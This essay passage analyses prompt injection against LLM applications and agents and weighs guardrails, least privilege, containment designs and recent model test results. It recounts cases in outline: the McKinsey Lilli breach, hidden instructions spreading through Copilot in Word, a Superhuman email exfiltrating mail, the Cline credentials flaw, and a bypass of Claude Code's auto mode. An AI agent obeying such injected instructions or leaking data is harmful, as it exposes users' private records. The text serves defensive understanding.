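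The breach of Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal AI platform, matches one of Haddix's predictions even more closely. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) reported that the startup CodeWall directed an autonomous agent at Lilli in late February 2026. The agent started without credentials and gained full read and write access to the production database. It accessed 46.5 million chat messages and 728,000 files on a platform that more than 43,000 employees used. The system prompts were writable too, so an attacker could have changed how the assistant answered all of those employees, a danger Haddix had warned Martin about in 2023.

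These incidents make his stories easier to believe, but they are weak evidence of how common such failures are, because breaches that make the news are also a selected group. SRLabs describes its own finding as "one case, not a population" and says that a study of how often such flaws occur has yet to be done. Haddix could contribute to such a study without naming clients by publishing how many applications his company has tested and how many let the testers reach data they should not have seen.

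## Whether prompt injection can be fixed, and what he tells defenders to do

Haddix told South that he sometimes has no great answer when clients ask how to defend an application he has just broken into. He had said much the same in 2023, when the field was young. In the ITSPmagazine interview, he compared the first AI filters, which people were still inventing, to the input checks that web security already used, so it was reasonable to expect improvement. But around the turn of 2026, he told South that "with this architecture" he did not think anyone would ever be able to completely guarantee that a conversation between a user and a model was safe.

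The later claim is about LLMs themselves, so better filters would not refute it. A model that resisted 999 out of 1,000 attacks would not refute it either, because Haddix ruled out only a complete guarantee, and only for current kinds of models.

### Why he doubts a complete fix

Haddix said developers build LLMs to answer questions, so he does not blame a model for answering his. Developers can train a model to avoid certain topics, and they have trained models so that the exact wording of some early jailbreaks no longer works. But some techniques that worked on the first models still worked on GPT-5.2, then a new OpenAI model.

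This helps explain why injection has lasted, but it doesn't prove it will always work. Help desk staff also answer questions all day, and they learn to refuse some. David C's point that an LLM doesn't separate instructions from data is a stronger reason to expect injection to last, and Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) makes the same point.

Developers label text by its source, but models use the labels badly. Willison, in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*, describes a study by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which found that models relied more on the style of a passage than on its label. When the researchers rewrote hostile text in another style but kept its meaning, the average success rate of attacks fell from 61 to 10 percent. They expect defenders to keep responding to one attack after another unless models become genuinely able to tell sources apart, which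 leaves open whether better training could achieve that.

Suppliers have also struggled to fix prompt injection. Håkon Måløy found that instructions hidden in a document could make Copilot in Microsoft Word copy them into new documents, which could then spread them further. Willison reports that after 144 days to work on it, Microsoft still had no fix for the whole class of attack. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

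### What each layer stops and what it costs

Haddix therefore recommends several layers of defence. In the August 2025 video with NetworkChuck, according to Video Highlight, he named ordinary web security, a "firewall" for the model, and least privilege. He gave South a longer list, which added a safety-tuned model and security instructions in the system prompt. He said clients' eyes get very big when they hear the list.

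Ordinary web security comes first. The insurer's application would check its input and encode its output, so that a customer's browser displays the model's text instead of running any code in it. Developers know how to do this, and it costs little. It can keep stolen data from leaving even though it can't stop anyone from manipulating the model. In January 2026 Willison described an attack on the email product Superhuman, in which one hostile email made the AI assistant send out the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical ones. The root cause was a web security rule that let the page load images from a Google address where an attacker could collect data.

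The next defense is guardrails on the model's input and output. OWASP's *Builders and Breakers* (2026) lists typical checks, such as scanning input for injections and jailbreaks and output for sensitive data. At the insurer, an input guardrail might catch a well-known jailbreak, and an output guardrail might catch a bank account number. Each check can add delay, and a strict guardrail may also block honest customers, such as someone whose claim involves arson. Haddix told South that current guardrails are "pretty weak", and his company has catalogued roughly 60 ways to get past them.

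Security instructions in the system prompt are the easiest layer to add, since they need only a few lines of text. Schulhoff, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, calls them the worst defence. He ran HackAPrompt, a 2023 competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks, and reports that they did not work at all there. In a later challenge, Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to get an AI assistant to reveal a secret by emailing it, and Willison reports that all 6,000 attempts failed. The assistant's prompt contained rules against injection, but it also ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model from Anthropic, so the test can't show how much the rules contributed.

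A safety-tuned model comes trained by its maker to resist known attacks. A company that rents one gets this protection without doing the training itself, but it has fewer models to choose from, and the one it picks may refuse some reasonable requests.

Least privilege works differently, because it limits the damage after an injection has succeeded. The cost is engineering work and a less useful assistant.

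Permissions are also easy to get wrong. Cline, which makes a coding tool, used an AI agent to sort bug reports and gave it no access to the credentials for publishing releases. But the agent used the same stored files as the release process, which did have those credentials. Willison describes how an anonymous attacker used this flaw to publish an altered version of Cline's product, though the change did little harm. O'Reilly describes a similar gap at Salesforce, where customer data could be sent to any web address on a trusted list. One address had expired, and researchers registered it for about five dollars.

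### The 98 percent remark

Haddix told South that all these layers together get a defender only to the "98 percentile". He was estimating in conversation and did not say what the figure measured. He may have meant the share of attacks blocked, or how a well-defended system compares with others. Schulhoff said in the Lenny's Podcast episode *Sander Schulhoff 2.0* that nobody would really quote a figure like 99 percent, because there are so many possible attacks that such a figure is very difficult to estimate.

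The attack in the earlier example works once in fifty independent tries, or 2 percent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 51 percent after 35 attempts and 87 percent after 100. That would be poor protection for an application where one success exposes every customer's records, but it might be adequate for an assistant that only looks up opening hours.

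Real attempts are not independent, though. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in about 38 percent of cases after ten tries and 99 percent after 100. The measured figures were 33.6 and 63 percent. Some targets probably fail quickly while others withstand almost every attack, so the formula overestimates how often repeated attempts succeed.

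Layers can also fail together. Suppose an input guardrail and an output guardrail each miss one attack in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one attack in a hundred gets past both, but if the same disguise works against both, one in ten still does. So a company with one guardrail would probably gain more from tighter permissions than from a second guardrail.

### Investigating an attack that got through

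If some attacks will succeed, a company needs to be able to investigate them. On AI Security Podcast in September 2025, Haddix and Daniel Miessler discussed how privacy rules in some regions make this harder by preventing companies from logging what users type. An investigator at the insurer would want the customer's messages, the documents the application retrieved and the actions the model took. Without the messages and documents, the investigator may be unable to tell an attack from a fault. A malicious prompt is also hard to search for because it can look like any other message.

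The insurer could probably still log the assistant's actions. If the log showed it opening 400 customers' files in an hour, the insurer would know enough to raise an alarm and shut it down, but would not know the cause. Keeping every conversation is also risky, as Haddix's client with the leaking chat feature found. Haddix's list of layers for South did not include logging.

### Whether guardrails are worth having

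Schulhoff thinks that guardrails do not work and that they make companies overconfident. His best argument is that vendors typically test a guardrail by counting how many of a fixed set of attacks it stops. People wrote those attacks to fool other models, so the guardrail looks better than it is. When Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic let people and software adapt their attacks to each defence, every defence they tested was easy to break, including ones with excellent published results. In his live competitions, guardrails slowed people down but did not make them give up.

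He also argues that because there are far more possible prompts than atoms in the universe, even a guardrail that stops 99 percent of attacks would miss an enormous number. This argument is much less convincing, because attackers do not choose prompts at random and nearly all possible prompts are gibberish.

Haddix agrees with much of this. He calls guardrails weak, and his main argument is close to Schulhoff's advice to test the connections between a model and other software. But Haddix still tells clients to install guardrails, while Schulhoff sees little use for them beyond narrow jobs such as stopping a chatbot from discussing competitors. Like Haddix, Schulhoff has something to sell. He tells companies to hire or train an expert, and he runs courses that train such experts.

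Correct permissions protect private data, but they don't necessarily stop someone from adding false information. Schulhoff underestimates this risk when he writes that a chatbot connected to a store of documents has no injection problem as long as the company sets its permissions correctly. Haddix's work for a security client is a counterexample, since his team got false information into the client's product without needing to read anything forbidden.

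Brauchler (2025) takes a position between the two in *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*. He works for the security company NCC Group, whose team has examined dozens of AI applications. He expects attackers to get past every guardrail eventually, so he would use guardrails only as a backup to stronger controls. His approach seems right for applications that hold valuable data and is close to what Haddix recommends.

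The best recent evidence for guardrails comes from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. In its "auto mode", a second model reviews each action before the agent takes it. According to Willison, Anthropic reported in August 2026 on a study of 1,053 paid testers who were approving the agent's actions themselves. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89 percent of those actions, but would still have let through about one in nine.

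Later that month the researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got past auto mode about 80 percent of the time. In a few runs the agent detected the hostile program and tried to stop it, but the guardrail blocked the attempt. Willison accepted a reader's objection that this was not classic prompt injection, because the agent was not following planted instructions. The attack still shows that a defence with good test results can fail against an attack the tests did not cover.

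### Designs that limit an injected model

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", prefers to assume that some injections will succeed and to limit what they can do. He looks for LLMs that have access to private data, read untrusted content and can send data out, a combination he calls the lethal trifecta. An attacker needs all three to steal data, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict without making the application much less useful.

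OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, does this by limiting the requests ChatGPT can send to the outside world. A hostile web page can still distort an answer, but getting private data out is much harder. Willison likes the design because fixed rules enforce it, and no prompt can override them. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the mode makes ChatGPT less useful and is meant for people at higher risk.

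CaMeL, a design that Google researchers published in 2025, applies a similar idea to agents. The system turns the user's request into a plan before it reads any untrusted text, so a hostile email can't add a new step. It also tracks where each piece of data came from and checks this before passing the data to a tool. Willison called CaMeL "a promising new direction" in an April 2025 post, which is listed in the notes to the Lenny's Podcast episode *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*.

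Schulhoff was more doubtful at first. He described CaMeL as a way to grant only the permissions a task needs, and argued that it would fail when an assistant had to both read and send email. In February 2026 he added a correction saying that he had misdescribed the original design and that this attack does not work against it. His practical objection that CaMeL is too complex for most engineering teams probably still stands, and it can be hard to know in advance which permissions a task will need.

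Fixed rules can also have holes. Anthropic had restricted which web addresses its Claude assistant could open, to stop attackers from using those addresses to carry data out. The researcher Ayush Paul found an exception to the rule that let an attacker extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the exception, which closed that route whatever wording an attacker used. A guardrail is much harder to repair this way, because a newly disguised attack may still get past it.

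The payments company Stripe also chose containment. In the conference talk *Breaking the Lethal Trifecta* (2026), a Stripe engineer described controlling what agents can send out and asking people to confirm some actions. Confirmation can fail, as it did in the Claude Code study, where most testers approved a clearly dangerous command. It is likely to work better when an agent asks rarely and the action is easy to understand.

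Haddix's advice on least privilege has the same aim, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives companies similar advice. But Haddix presents least privilege as one layer among several, while Willison would build the application around it. Willison's approach seems better for agents with access to private data, because it does not depend on recognising the attack.

Willison has been less successful at predicting disasters. In *AI's Security Crisis*, he said he expected a major breach within six months of a podcast recorded in mid-2025. In May 2026, he wrote that a major security disaster involving AI agents had still not happened.

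### How well recent models resist

One reason may be that models have improved. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection test. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures for Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5, and VentureBeat gives figures for the earlier Opus 4.6. The Decoder reported the results for Opus 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 24 July.

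| Model | Test | Amount of testing | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding tasks | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, with attacks that adapt | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
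| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Web browsing | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

Opus 4.8, the model before Opus 5, scored 5.5 percent on the same general test and 2.09 percent on the coding test. If 2 percent of independent attempts succeeded, as in the illustration, an attacker would have about a 26 percent chance of success within 15 attempts, whereas Opus 5's result was 2.0 percent. So on this test, a model alone did far better than a fully defended application would under that reading of Haddix's figure. These results may be out of date, since Anthropic has released a newer model, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

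ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* reports that, according to Boris Cherny of Anthropic, the success rate of prompt injection falls to about zero when Claude Code combines a well-trained model, checks for injection and auto mode. Willison reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts across 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and none succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models in auto mode. This supports Haddix's belief in layered defenses and makes his 98 percent figure look pessimistic, at least for Claude Code. But Anthropic controls the model, the guardrail and the product, while a company that rents its model does not control all three.

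A score of zero doesn't prove that a model is immune. Even if the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be statistically compatible with a true success rate of slightly over 2 percent. Attackers also look for whatever the testers left out. Results vary greatly with the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack on restricted coding tasks and all 6,000 of Irarrázaval's emails, but most attacks on a graphical interface eventually succeeded. Willison was impressed by the email result, but he still advised against using such a model where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

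The improvement is real, and Haddix's comment that the old tricks still work needs updating for the best models. He is still right that nobody can give a complete guarantee, because no number of failed attacks can establish one. IronCore Labs gives a similarly mixed assessment in *Hacking AI Enabled Apps* (2026), which announces a talk by its chief executive, Patrick Walsh. The announcement promises "surprisingly optimistic results" from the previous few months, but also says that AI security still has far to go.

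### The measurement that would decide between them

Testers could settle much of the disagreement by attacking three versions of one realistic application. The first would have a strong model and broad permissions, the second would add guardrails, and the third would have tight permissions instead of guardrails. Skilled people and software would adapt their attacks to each version. Testers would record how often an attacker stole data or caused a harmful action after one, ten and 100 attempts, and how many ordinary requests each version wrongly refused. If Schulhoff is right, the guardrails should make little difference. Haddix would presumably expect them to help somewhat, and Willison would expect tight permissions to prevent the worst damage even when injections succeed.

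The graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6 is a small part of this experiment. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts by just over a quarter. This contradicts Schulhoff's claim that guardrails simply don't work, but the effect is too small for anyone to rely on them alone. The result fits Haddix's description of them as "pretty weak" fairly well, though the test did not include a version with tighter permissions.
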